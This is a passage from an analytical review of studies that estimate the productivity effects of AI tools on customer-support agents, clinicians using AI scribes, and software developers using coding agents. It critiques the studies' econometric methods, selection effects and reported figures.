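| Sun and Abraham's method | 0.521 (0.094) | 26% |
| Imputation | 0.576 (0.070) | 29% |
| Start dates predicted from the team's first date | 0.550 (0.094) | 28% |
| Pilot, 22 agents with access | 0.202 (0.085) | 10% |

The first three rows show how much of the raw difference comes from who the users were and how long they had been in the job. Agents who never got the assistant improved from about 1.8 issues an hour when they started to about 2.5 after eight to ten months. That is a rise of nearly 40 per cent, so a study that ignored time on the job could easily credit the tool with gains that came from practice.

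The paper describes the staggered-robust estimates as similar to the main one. They have the same sign, but three of the four are well above the main regression's confidence interval, whose upper bound is about 0.36. An effect that grows over time could lower the regression estimate, but the event study shows a jump in the first month, a slight further rise in the second and a flat line after that. Growth among ordinary adopters therefore probably explains little of the gap.

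New recruits may explain more of it. Nearly 300 users have no data from before they got the assistant, apparently because most had it from their first month. These agents were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months and more than 3 after five. Because the regression has an intercept for each agent, it can use them only as a comparison group for others, and their unusually fast improvement would lower the estimate. The figure from de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's method may be low simply because the method's original version measures only the first period of use.

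Most of the gain was in speed. Chats became 8.5 per cent shorter, and agents completed about 15 per cent more of them per hour. Shorter chats alone would have allowed a rise of about 9 per cent, so agents must also have handled more chats at once. The share of issues resolved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points, and customer satisfaction did not change.

The headline figure also comes from only 2,163 of the 5,172 agents mentioned in the abstract, because some subcontractors didn't consistently record whether agents had resolved the issue. When the researchers weighted agents by the number of chats they handled, the effect fell to 0.252, or about 10 per cent of the average in that analysis, compared with 14 per cent on the same basis without weighting. The busiest agents evidently gained less, so the company's total output probably rose by less than the typical agent's.

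### Whether managers picked stronger agents

Before the rollout, the agents who later got the assistant were somewhat better than those who never did. They resolved 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7, and 82 per cent of their chats, compared with 78 per cent. Comparing agents at the same location in the same month reduces the hourly gap to 0.11 issues.

Many of the never-adopters, however, had probably left before the rollout began. They handled about 270 chats each in total, at 83 a month, which suggests that they appear in the data for only about three months on average.

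A lasting lead doesn't bias the main estimate, but if half of the 0.11 would have faded anyway, the estimate is too low by about 0.055. It would be worse if managers had favoured agents who were improving quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address this by using the date the first person in a team got access to predict when the rest of the team did. A manager's choice between two teammates can't affect that date.

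This method gives a larger effect, 0.55, so favouritism within teams does not seem to have inflated the main result. But nearly all of the increase comes from the share of issues resolved, which rises by 7.4 percentage points instead of 1.3, while the effects on speed barely change. Something else may have changed in the teams that started early, in which case 0.55 is too high.

None of the nine coefficients for chat length before adoption differs significantly from zero, and the largest is 0.9 minutes. The largest change between neighbouring periods before adoption was 1.2 minutes, while chats became 4.1 minutes shorter as soon as agents got access. Ignoring noise, under Rambachan and Roth's first rule, the first-period effect would hold up under a violation of parallel trends about 3.5 times as large as any seen before adoption. By the fourth period, a violation of roughly the size already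 seen would remove the effect.

The company chose at random which of about 50 agents got the assistant in the pilot. Random assignment should have made the pilot the best evidence, but the records identify only the 22 agents who received the assistant, so the researchers had to compare them with all untreated colleagues. The result is another difference-in-differences estimate, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 19 per cent.

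Departures are another possible source of error. Agents with access were 8.7 percentage points less likely to leave in a given month, and the reduction was largest among newer agents. The paper cautions that managers may have given licences to people they expected to stay. Because agents without access left more often, the comparison group contains more final months, when output may dip. The resulting error is probably small, since a 10 per cent drop in the final month would add only about 1 percentage point to the estimated gain. The company also gave departing users' licences to new agents, so the group with access in later months differs somewhat from the one managers first chose.

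### Which agents gained

In *Generative AI at Work*, the weakest fifth of agents resolved 0.53 more issues an hour with AI, a gain of 36 per cent, while the strongest fifth gained almost nothing (0.015, with a standard error of 0.065). The three groups in between gained 0.26 to 0.32. The share of chats that the strongest agents resolved fell slightly, as did their satisfaction scores.

Regression to the mean could produce part of this pattern. The researchers ranked agents by their previous three months, so the bottom fifth includes agents who had just had a bad spell. As a check, they plotted raw output for strong, middling and weak agents and found that all three groups improved after adoption. But agents also improve with time on the job, which can hide a recovery among the weak agents. A better test would compare weak agents who got the assistant with equally weak agents who didn't.

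The results by experience have a different problem. Agents in their first month on the job gained 0.71 issues an hour, and those with more than a year gained 0.03. The regression behind these estimates leaves out the intercepts for months on the job that the main regression includes. New agents improve fast without AI, so some of the 0.71 must be normal progress. The comparison between recruits with and without the assistant is more convincing because both groups have spent the same time in the job, and it also shows a large gain for beginners.

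Agents followed 38 per cent of the suggestions on average. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month gained 0.21 issues an hour, and the fifth who followed the most gained 0.43. This gap doesn't establish that following more suggestions raises output, since agents may follow more of them when the suggestions suit their work. Agents also followed more suggestions over time, yet the average gain stayed flat after the second month. If following suggestions were the main cause of the gap, the gain should have kept growing.

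### What the outages show about learning

The assistant occasionally broke down for minutes or hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed it and almost no chats received suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used such outages to test whether agents had learned anything they retained without the suggestions. They could measure only chat length, because the data on resolved issues are monthly.

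Agents who used the assistant had chats about 4 minutes shorter from the start when it was working. During outages, their chats did not differ significantly in length from those before adoption in any of the first six periods after it, but were 7.8 and 8.5 minutes shorter in the next two. The agents who had followed suggestions most closely account for this improvement during outages, and the paper concludes that they had learned lasting skills.

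There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Agents who had learned from the assistant might keep much of their speed without it, but it is hard to see why they would save twice as many minutes per chat as they did with it. The paper acknowledges that outages were not random and that the chats during them may have been different. A chat may also be short because it ended before the problem was solved.

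In this comparison, too, chats were already getting shorter before adoption, by 3.4 minutes over the nine periods before it among agents who later followed suggestions closely. By the seventh period after adoption, these agents' chats had shortened by 8.6 minutes, and the same trend would account for about 2.6 of those minutes.

The outages provide some evidence that agents who have used the assistant for several months have not forgotten how to work unaided, but the estimates for the early months are too noisy to support much of a conclusion either way. Outages also can't be used to measure whether agents get better at using the assistant, since they work without it during an outage. The flat event-study line is more relevant to forecasters. It suggests that most of the benefit arrived within two months, although few agents remain in the data for long after adoption.

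### Later and randomised studies

The 15 per cent figure measures the effect of a tool based on GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021, so it is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. It may still be evidence of how a benefit spreads through a workforce, which randomised studies can test without relying on managers' choices.

The closest match to this rollout is a year-long experiment that began in December 2020, in which a company gave its chat agents an assistant on randomly chosen dates. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2025) checked five agent characteristics, including experience and speed, and found that none significantly predicted the start date. With only 138 agents, this check could miss a moderate difference. Agents who worked only on chat started 29 days earlier on average, with a standard error of 17.

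Access to AI made agents reply 22 per cent faster, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. They also sent more messages, so the gain in chats completed may have been smaller. The effect on reply time was about a third larger for agents with less than 190 days of experience than for other agents. The effect appeared immediately and stayed roughly constant. The developer did not update the model during the study, so model updates can't have hidden a learning curve or created the appearance of one. The standard regression and an estimator designed for staggered adoption gave consistent results, as they should when an effect does not change over time.

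The Alibaba trial, which ran for four weeks in early 2024, found a much smaller gain in speed. Ni and colleagues studied 5,940 agents with less than a year of experience. Access cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9 per cent, but the length of the whole chat by only 1.1 per cent. Ratings rose slightly, by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, and customers came back with the same problem as often as before.

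The work itself probably explains much of the difference from the American company. Alibaba's chats lasted under 8 minutes, and identifying the problem took only 36 seconds. The assistant mainly helped with this first stage and couldn't offer refunds or solutions that the rules didn't allow. Agents also used its suggestions in only about 29 per cent of their chats on an average day.

Agents' choices about using the assistant show why random access matters. Newer agents and those with lower ratings used it more, so comparing users with non-users would have meant comparing weaker agents with stronger ones. Agents also used it less when they had many chats open at once, so comparing chats with and without AI would have mixed the tool's effect with the effect of a lighter workload.

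Even this trial leaves some doubt about who gained most. Among agents with access, the average rating of the lowest-rated fifth rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect of access for them is 0.81. This implies that similar agents without the assistant would not have improved, although people picked for a month of low ratings normally do better in the next. This may be because the regression compared each fifth with the whole control group, which would put regression to the mean into the estimates. The evidence that the best agents did worse is a little firmer, because their customers were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem.

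More recent tools talk to customers directly. The Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes a later experiment on Alibaba's Taobao platform, in which a worker monitors an AI agent and steps in when it fails. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that service became faster but worse on chats the AI could handle, while the same workers became both faster and better on chats it could not. A study that used the second group of chats as its comparison group would have missed part of the benefit and exaggerated the loss of quality. Comparing workers instead of chats avoids this error, and the platform's method of assigning chats did not change during the experiment.

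The advantage of similar tasks disappears if AI changes which customers reach the worker. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing trial with 40 sales agents in which AI screened out uninterested customers. Skilled agents benefited most, while weaker ones took longer because the remaining customers were harder to deal with. This is the opposite of the pattern in the chat studies. Because the screening changes the mix of customers, time per customer no longer measures the same work before and after adoption.

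Some customer-service experiments do not measure uplift to workers. In one trial in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), an online retailer's chatbot answered questions from shoppers who would otherwise have received an automatic notice that no service was available. Any gain in sales is the value of having some service instead of none, so it should not be averaged with results from studies of human agents.

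## Medicine: clinicians who opt in to AI scribes

Clinicians mostly decide for themselves whether to get an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note, whereas managers decided who got the assistant in the best-known study of customer support. Clinicians also choose which visits to use the scribe in, and either choice can distort an estimate of its effect. Time is easy to measure because the electronic health record logs how long each clinician spends in it. Output is harder to measure because the usual American measure of a doctor's work is based on bills, which depend partly on the notes the scribe drafts.

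### 1,809 adopters at five medical centres

In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) studied 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five American academic medical centres that introduced AI scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. 1,809 of the clinicians adopted one. At four of the centres, eligible clinicians opted in. Some centres let anyone apply, while others required a minimum number of patients or a nomination from leadership.

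The study counts clinicians as adopters from the day they got access, so its estimates are intention-to-treat effects for clinicians, most of whom had asked for the tool. Only 577 of them are known to have used it in at least half of their visits. The main estimates come from a two-way fixed effects regression, and times are reported per 8 hours of scheduled patient care.

| Outcome | Estimated change (95% interval) | As a share of adopters' starting level |
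|---|---|---|
| Total time in the record | −13.4 minutes (−17.7 to −9.1) | −3.0% |
| Time on documentation | −16.0 minutes (−18.3 to −13.7) | −10.0% |
| Record time outside working hours | −3.1 minutes (−6.8 to 0.5) | −1.5% |
| Visits per week | +0.49 (0.17 to 0.81) | +1.7% |

Clinicians saved more time on notes than in the electronic health record overall, so they may have spent some of the time saved on other tasks in the record, such as answering patients' messages.

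One centre, Mass General Brigham in Boston, supplied 74 per cent of the non-adopters but only 21 per cent of the adopters. A change in how Boston clinicians used the electronic health record could therefore look like an effect of the scribe elsewhere. Rotenstein and colleagues got similar results when they dropped each centre in turn and when they limited the comparison group to clinicians who later adopted a scribe, so Boston alone is unlikely to have produced the result.

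### Adopters started with more to save

Before the rollout, adopters spent 7.36 hours in the electronic health record per 8 scheduled hours, compared with 7.03 for non-adopters. Those who became heavy users, with the scribe on in at least half of their visits, spent 7.94. If clinicians sign up when their paperwork is unusually heavy, some of the later drop in hours is regression to the mean. The table shows how much of the initial gap would have to close without the scribe to account for the whole estimated effect.

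| | Lead over non-adopters before the rollout | Estimated saving | Share of the lead that would have to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record time, all adopters | 20 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 68% |
| Record time, heavy users | 55 minutes | 21.3 minutes | 39% |
| Documentation, all adopters | 8 minutes | 16.0 minutes | More than all of it |
| Documentation, heavy users | 18 minutes | 27.3 minutes | More than all of it |

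This explanation can't account for the whole documentation saving, because half of it would remain even if adopters' entire starting lead had vanished. The saving in total record time would be explained if 68 per cent of the lead had faded, but that seems unlikely. The starting figures are averages from before anyone at the centre had a scribe, so one bad month would have little effect on them, and much of the lead probably reflects lasting differences in patients and habits.

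A smaller fade could still account for most of the apparent advantage of heavy use. Suppose a fifth of each group's lead would have disappeared anyway. The saving in record time for heavy users drops from 21.3 minutes to about 10. For all other adopters, who started only 5 minutes above non-adopters, it drops from 9.1 to 8. (This second group includes 452 people whose amount of use is unknown.)

The pattern is most extreme among the 37 trainee doctors who adopted. They started at 6.19 hours of documentation, compared with 4.96 for other trainees, and ended at 4.94, compared with 4.90. The model's estimate of the scribe's effect is a saving of 94 minutes. A very useful scribe would produce these numbers, but so would trainees signing up during a rotation with heavy paperwork and then moving to a lighter one. Fully qualified physicians, who make up 87 per cent of adopters, saved 8.2 minutes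 of record time and 13.3 minutes of documentation time.

An event study could show whether paperwork rose just before clinicians signed up. Rotenstein and colleagues report that the confidence intervals for most months before adoption included zero, which is mildly reassuring. They also find a significant fall in after-hours work with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, but not with the main regression. A month of heavy paperwork just before signing up could explain the difference, but so could the different weights the two methods give to clinicians.

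### Why the raw averages show twice the saving

The paper also gives unadjusted averages, which imply a saving of 26 minutes in total record time instead of 13.4. The last row of this table is the first row minus the second.

| Hours per 8 scheduled hours | Adopters | Non-adopters | Difference in changes | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total record time | 7.36 to 6.77 | 7.03 to 6.87 | −26 minutes | −13.4 minutes |
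| Documentation | 2.68 to 2.57 | 2.55 to 2.66 | −13 minutes | −16.0 minutes |
| Everything else in the record | 4.68 to 4.20 | 4.48 to 4.21 | −13 minutes | +2.6 minutes |

The two calculations define "after" differently. In the model, the "after" period begins for each clinician when she gets access to the scribe. In the raw averages, it begins for everyone at a centre in the month when the first clinician there got access, so someone who received the scribe a year later has a year without it counted as "after".

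Those extra months should make the raw saving smaller than the model's estimate, and they do for documentation. For total record time, however, the raw saving is larger, and all of the difference comes from work other than notes. Adopters cut their time on tasks such as reading charts and answering messages by 13 minutes more than non-adopters did, although a scribe does little of that work.

One possible reason is that adopters' other record work was already falling before they got the scribe. Another is that something changed at the centres where most adopters worked. The model removes most of this fall because it estimates a change at each person's own start date. But it uses the same month intercepts for all five centres, so it may not remove all of it. The documentation estimate is therefore the more reliable of the two, since its raw and modelled figures roughly agree and a note-writing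 tool should affect notes.

### A rollout of eligibility, and 35 extra units

If the health system decides when clinicians get access to a scribe, they can't choose to sign up when they are busiest. In *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) studied such a rollout in an academic network with six hospitals. They followed 1,868 physicians from May 2024 to November 2025 and compared those already eligible for a scribe with those still waiting. Physicians did not know their eligibility dates in advance. Within a month of becoming eligible, 56 per cent had created an AI note, and within fourteen months nearly all had.

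This design handles individual choice better than the five-centre study, but its validity depends on how the network ordered the rollout. The paper calls the timing plausibly exogenous, meaning unrelated to how physicians' output would have changed without the scribes, but doesn't explain who went first or why. If the network started with clinics that were already expanding, the estimated effect of the scribes includes that growth.

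The main outcome is the work relative value unit, which American health systems use to measure and pay for physicians' work. A short, simple office visit counts as 1.30 units and a long, complex one as 2.80. Aslim and colleagues report that eligibility raised output by about 35 units per physician per month, which they describe as 21 per cent of the earlier average of 226.8. But 35 is only 15 per cent of 226.8. A 21 per cent rise would require about 48 extra units, or an earlier average of 167. The headline figure of "approximately 20 percent" in the version of 22 July 2026 doesn't match the reported units either.

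The other results make even 35 units hard to explain. Physicians had five to six more visits a month and about three more high-complexity visits. Suppose, generously, that all six extra visits were long and complex, and that three existing visits also moved from the short kind to the long kind:

6 × 2.80 + 3 × (2.80 − 1.30) = 21.3 units

If the three complex visits were among the extra ones and the rest were short, the total would be about 12 units, so at least 14 must come from something else. Procedures also carry units, but it isn't obvious how a tool that drafts notes could increase them by this much.

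The number of notes raises the same doubt. After eligibility, physicians created an average of 29 AI notes a month, so 35 extra units amount to 1.2 units per note. To explain the whole increase, each note would have had to add nearly as many units as an extra short visit. Some of the 35 units probably reflect the order of the rollout or another change at the same time. The 20 per cent is not an appropriate measure of uplift until the components add up.

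### Fuller notes can raise bills without more care

American office visits have five billing levels, and the note has to support the level billed. Suppose ten of a doctor's visits each month are long and complex, but she bills them as short ones because she has no time to write them up fully. With a scribe's complete notes, those ten visits count for 28 units instead of 13, so her measured output rises even though her patients receive the same care.

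Aslim and colleagues acknowledge that visits may have been underbilled before, but argue that the gains still correspond to work physicians really did. That addresses a worry about overbilling, but it doesn't show that the increase is uplift. If doctors did the same work before and didn't bill for it, the scribe raised revenue without raising output.

In a study of 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the 698 adopters billed 5.8 per cent more units a week and had 2.8 per cent more visits, according to a UCSF summary. Units per visit therefore rose by about 2.9 per cent (1.058 / 1.028), so about half of the increase in units came from more visits and half from more units per visit. The lead author, A Jay Holmgren, says it is still unclear whether the gains reflect additional services or changes in coding. Insurers denied no larger a share of adopters' claims,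 which suggests that the notes met insurers' standards but can't show whether patients received more care.

In the five-centre study, adoption brought in an extra $167 per clinician per month at Medicare rates. With about 2.1 extra visits a month, that is $79 per visit, within the range Medicare pays for an ordinary office visit, so higher coding seems to have contributed little to the increase. The San Francisco physicians also account for 552 of that study's adopters, so the two results are not independent.

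A Wisconsin trial provides direct evidence that scribes change the link between notes and bills. Professional coders scored how well the billed diagnoses matched the documentation in a sample of 6,110 notes. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports an average score of 6.87 out of 10 for AI-drafted notes and 5.94 for notes that clinicians wrote themselves. More accurate bills are useful to a hospital, but a forecaster interested in output should count visits and treat any rise in units per visit as unexplained until someone has checked what happened in the visits.

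### Choosing the visits in which to use it

A clinician with a scribe can still write any note by hand, so comparing AI notes with other notes has the same weakness as comparing support chats with and without AI. A hypothetical doctor has 50 simple visits, whose notes take 4 minutes each, and 50 complex visits, whose notes take 10. She uses a scribe in 40 of the simple visits and 10 of the complex ones, and it saves her no time. Her AI notes still average 5.2 minutes and her other notes 8.8, because she used the scribe mostly for simple visits.

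| | Simple visits | Complex visits | Average time per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the scribe | 40 | 10 | 5.2 minutes |
| Without it | 10 | 40 | 8.8 minutes |

The notes written with AI look 41 per cent faster, although the clinician's total time hasn't changed. An intercept for each clinician doesn't correct this, because the same clinician writes both kinds of note.

Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied 14 emergency departments in one health system where clinicians chose whether to use the scribe for each note. About half of the 329 clinicians used it, and all of these users also wrote notes without it. The median user used it for 16 per cent of notes. Visits with the scribe were less likely to involve the most urgent patients (1.0 per cent, compared with 1.9 without it), children (19.4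 compared with 23.9) or arrival by ambulance (15.6 compared with 17.8). These differences are modest, but clinicians deciding whether to record probably care more about whether the patient can talk and whether the history is easy to follow, which the records can't show.

The same clinicians finished 94.0 per cent of their AI notes within 72 hours, compared with 90.7 per cent of their other notes. Kashiouris and colleagues attribute the difference to the tool because the clinician and the note template were the same. But the visits differed, and clinicians may well have used the scribe for visits whose notes they would have finished promptly anyway.

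Active editing time did not differ between a clinician's AI notes and other notes (median difference 0.17 minutes, interval −1.00 to 1.55). The scribe may still have saved time, because the measure starts once a first draft exists and so excludes the drafting, which the scribe does.

The study's difference-in-differences analysis can't settle the matter either. Its "before" figure for the treated group comes from 205 notes by two or three early users who already had the scribe, and its "after" figure comes from 166 clinicians. The result, a relative delay of 5.06 hours in finishing notes (p = 0.337), therefore compares a few enthusiasts with a much broader group of users, rather than the same people before and after they adopted.

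Other emergency departments show stronger selection. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that a 2026 study by Preiksaitis and colleagues found 28 per cent less documentation time during shifts for visits with a scribe. Physicians used the scribe in only 11 per cent of visits, mostly those with less urgent patients and no interpreter, and a tenth of users accounted for 70 per cent of its use. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a Stanford cohort study, used a comparison group that combined visits to physicians who never used the scribe with visits in which users had left it off. This mixes differences between physicians with differences between visits.

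Clinicians can also choose the sessions in which a scribe is studied. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), observers timed nine experienced users at a Singapore hospital. Each clinician picked one clinic session with the scribe and a similar one without it. Documentation took 15 per cent less time with the scribe, 4.5 minutes instead of 5.3, but the total time per patient did not change significantly. Direct observation avoids the errors of computer logs, but the clinicians chose the sessions and knew that the observers were assessing the scribe.

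Adding up all of a clinician's time, whether or not the scribe was on, removes selection by visit. The five-centre study and the randomised trials do this.

### What the randomised trials found

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial, led by Paul Lukac at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. Physicians assigned to Nabla spent 9.5 per cent less time on notes than the control group, with an interval from 1.8 to 17.2 per cent less. Those assigned to Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7 per cent less time, with an interval from 9.4 per cent less to 5.9 per cent more. The difference between the products is about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error nearly as large, so the trial gives only borderline evidence that one is better. Physicians used their assigned scribe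 in about a third of visits.

The Wisconsin trial, described by Afshar and Baumann, randomised start dates for 66 clinicians across three waves over 24 weeks, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. Time in notes fell by 0.34 hours per 8-hour day, or about 20 minutes, with an interval from 15 to 26 minutes. That estimate excludes the most extreme 0.5 per cent of observations, which came from errors in scaling the logs to a standard day. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives the saving with them included, 0.36 hours. The fall in work outside working hours was no longer significant once the researchers removed the outliers.

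The Wisconsin clinicians used the scribe for a median of 71 per cent of notes, far more than those in Los Angeles. The trial accepted only people who were willing to use it and completed the training. The vendor could also update the software without notice, so the result is an average over whatever versions were running.

The measured effect of an AI scribe also depends on what clinicians used before. In Wisconsin, 18 per cent had worked with a human scribe. In a small emergency-department pilot by Morey and colleagues, which *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* also covers, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of adult patients with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. A hospital that replaces human scribes with AI may therefore save money while its doctors spend more time on notes. After its trial, the Wisconsin health system cut the number of clinicians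 with remote human scribes from 250 to 35 and reduced its costs by $4.4 million, a saving that would not show up in measures of note time.

### Whether opting in inflates the estimates

Two further studies compared adopters only with themselves before adoption. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), 310 San Francisco physicians who chose to adopt cut their documentation time from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, Collier and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot for which McLeod Health, a hospital group in the Carolinas, chose clinicians from the 30 per cent who were most efficient at documentation. A third study, *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025), compared 125 volunteers in Chicago with non-users weighted to match them on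 specialty, time previously spent on notes and other traits.

| Study | Clinicians with the scribe | Compared with | Change in note time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and colleagues | 23 regular users, out of 49 who started | Their own past | −28% |
| San Francisco | 310 who opted in | Their own past | −22% |
| Pearlman and colleagues | 125 volunteers who used it | Weighted non-users | −16% |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 1,809 with access, mostly by opting in | Changes among other clinicians | −10% |
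| Wisconsin trial | 66 willing clinicians | Random later starters | About −13% |
| Los Angeles trial, Nabla | Randomly assigned | Random control group | −9.5% |
| Los Angeles trial, DAX Copilot | Randomly assigned | Random control group | −1.7% |

(The Wisconsin percentage is approximate. It divides the saving of 0.34 hours by the 2.68 hours that adopters in the five-centre study spent on documentation.)

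The largest figures come from the studies without a comparison group. The San Francisco fall of 4.9 minutes an hour is 39 minutes per 8 hours, more than twice the five-centre estimate. At McLeod, the clinicians were chosen for their efficiency, so regression to the mean should have made the scribe look less effective. But the analysis kept only the 23 who used it in more than a fifth of visits and had enough data. If the other 26 saved nothing, the average saving for all 49 would be about 13 per cent instead of 28.

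With a proper comparison group, voluntary adoption does not appear to inflate the documentation estimate much. The five-centre estimate of 10 per cent is within the range of the trial results. Matching by amount of use gives a similar result. Adopters in the five-centre study who weren't known to be heavy users saved 6 per cent, which is between the two results from Los Angeles, where use was also light. Heavy users saved 27 minutes, about a third more than the 20 minutes saved in Wisconsin, where use was also heavy. Some of that difference may come from the fading of heavy users' initial lead, though the products and clinics also differed.

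Selection doesn't always run in the same direction. Pearlman and colleagues found that volunteers in Chicago already spent less time on notes than non-users, a median of 7.5 minutes per appointment compared with 9.2, and scored higher on skill with the record system. Because of regression to the mean, an unweighted comparison there would understate the time saved.

Clinicians' reports of how much time a scribe saves them are a poor substitute for measuring it. In San Francisco, 86.5 per cent of surveyed physicians thought the scribe had reduced their documentation time, but those who believed this more strongly had not clearly saved more time.

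The trials provide little evidence about clinicians who don't want a scribe. The Wisconsin trial required clinicians to be willing to use one, and a smaller trial, *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025), also randomised volunteers. Differences in specialty between adopters and other clinicians would not change the estimated time savings much. In the five-centre study, primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes of documentation, other medical specialists 12.5 and surgeons 7.0, but the three groups adopted at similar rates. Reweighting these savings to match the specialty mix of all 8,581 clinicians gives an average of about 15 minutes instead of 16. Reluctant clinicians may still differ from keen ones within the same specialty, for example because they already write notes quickly.

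Neither the Los Angeles trial nor the Wisconsin trial lists visits or billed units among its main outcomes, so the evidence that scribes let clinicians see more patients still comes from those who opted in and from one rollout whose order nobody has explained.

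## Coding: developers who choose when and how much to use AI

Developers usually have more control over their use of AI than support agents or clinicians do. They decide when to start, how heavily to use it and often what to work on next, and any of these decisions can depend on how much they were about to produce anyway. He et al. studied an unusually long record of such decisions at the company with the doubling target, covering 802 developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

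The company sells customer support software to businesses. Some developers adopted Cursor in early 2025, but most started with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the months after the target. The main estimates use the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 451 adopted one of the tools and 113 never did. The early adopters among them started out nearly two standard deviations ahead.

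### From 42 per cent to 14

| Method | Effect of adoption (log points) | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline regression | 0.354 | 42% |
| The same, without never-adopters | 0.369 | 45% |
| Regression with calendar-month intercepts | 0.201 | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's method | 0.162 (not significant) | 18% |
| Imputation | 0.132 (p < 0.10) | 14% |

The baseline regression has an intercept for each developer but allows only one change over calendar time, a step in June 2025. Output across the company climbed steeply in early 2026, when almost everyone was already using AI. A single step can't capture that climb, so the regression attributes much of it to adoption. Month intercepts can capture it, and the resulting fall in the estimate from 42 to 22 per cent is a justified correction.

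The further drop to 14 or 18 per cent is harder to interpret. He and colleagues argue that the two staggered-robust methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they attribute the rise in early 2026 to calendar time instead of AI.

That argument is only partly convincing. Imputation estimates each month's background change from people without AI. If their output also rose, difference-in-differences is meant to subtract that rise, and doing so is a mistake only if AI caused it. An effect that grows over time doesn't explain the drop either, since it would make the standard regression's estimate too low. In any case, the imputation estimates show little growth, at 0.13 log points one month after adoption, 0.20 after three, 0.15 after six and 0.19 after nine.

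There is better evidence that some developers in the comparison group had used AI. The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and 36 of the 113 supposed never-adopters had at least one labelled pull request. Another 87 developers had one before their first recorded use of either tool. When He and colleagues counted these people as users in the months concerned, the baseline estimate rose from 0.354 to 0.410. Some of that rise may be mechanical, because months with more pull requests are more likely to include a labelled one. Repeating the two stricter methods with the corrected dates would be a natural test, but the paper reports the correction only for the baseline.

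If the outcome was slightly low in the reference month, that could also raise the regression's event-study estimates relative to the imputation estimates. The coefficients for earlier months range from −0.01 to 0.12, but none is significant.

Noise could also account for much of the difference between the estimates. A p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 implies that the 95 per cent interval around the imputation estimate runs from about zero to roughly 30 per cent, so the regression estimate of 22 per cent falls well within it. A fair reading of these results is an average gain of 14 to 22 per cent, and there is some reason to think that AI use in the comparison group has pulled the lower figures down.

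### The adoption jump and accumulated use

The headline gain of 1.46 is larger than any of those averages allows because it describes developers at their April 2026 level of use. It comes from a regression with two AI terms:

log Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + βDᵢₜ + λ log(1 + Lᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + εᵢₜ

Lᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the number of lines AI had written for developer i by the end of the previous month. The estimated jump at adoption, β, is 0.11, and the estimated gain from accumulated use, λ, is 0.025. At April 2026 usage, the two terms add up to 0.38 log points, or a factor of 1.46. Accumulated use accounts for about 0.27 of the 0.38 log points, which implies that AI had written around 50,000 lines for a typical developer.

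| AI-written lines so far | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied gain | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |

The logarithm makes early lines count for far more than later ones. Nearly two thirds of the gain from "accumulated use" comes from the first 1,000 lines, which someone using a coding agent can reach in days. Accumulated use can therefore account for most of the gain even though the event study's estimates level off after the first month.

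A heavy workload can inflate this measure, as it can any measure of accumulated use. He and colleagues use the previous month's figure to avoid the most direct form of this problem, and they treat λ as an association. They also tried replacing the measure with months since first use, which does not predict output in linear form (p = 0.36) but does in logarithmic form (p = 0.017). Both forms fit the data less well than any measure of lines. The evidence that developers keep improving with practice is therefore weak. The estimated gain in April 2026 is less sensitive to these choices, ranging from 1.33 to 1.59 across the five versions.

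However, all five come from the standard regression. Nine months after adoption, the gain estimated by imputation is a factor of about 1.21, which isn't significant.

### Between 1.46 and 2.09

Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold. A change in who worked at the company doesn't explain this, because the 246 developers active at both the start and the end of the period raised their own output 2.15-fold. The rise is larger still, at 2.31-fold, on the company's own metric, merged pull requests per engineer, which includes months in which people produced nothing.

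Dividing 2.09 by 1.46 leaves a factor of 1.43, an increase shared by users and non-users. AI may well explain some of it. Nearly everyone used the tools by early 2026, so a better model helped almost the whole sample in the same month, and the month intercepts absorbed most of the benefit. AI bots also reviewed everyone's pull requests, and some developers used AI tools that left no usage logs. But the shared increase also includes the effects of whatever the company changed in response to its target, and of ordinary changes in projects and staffing. The data contain no group of developers who experienced one of these changes without the others, so separating their effects would require a comparison with other companies.

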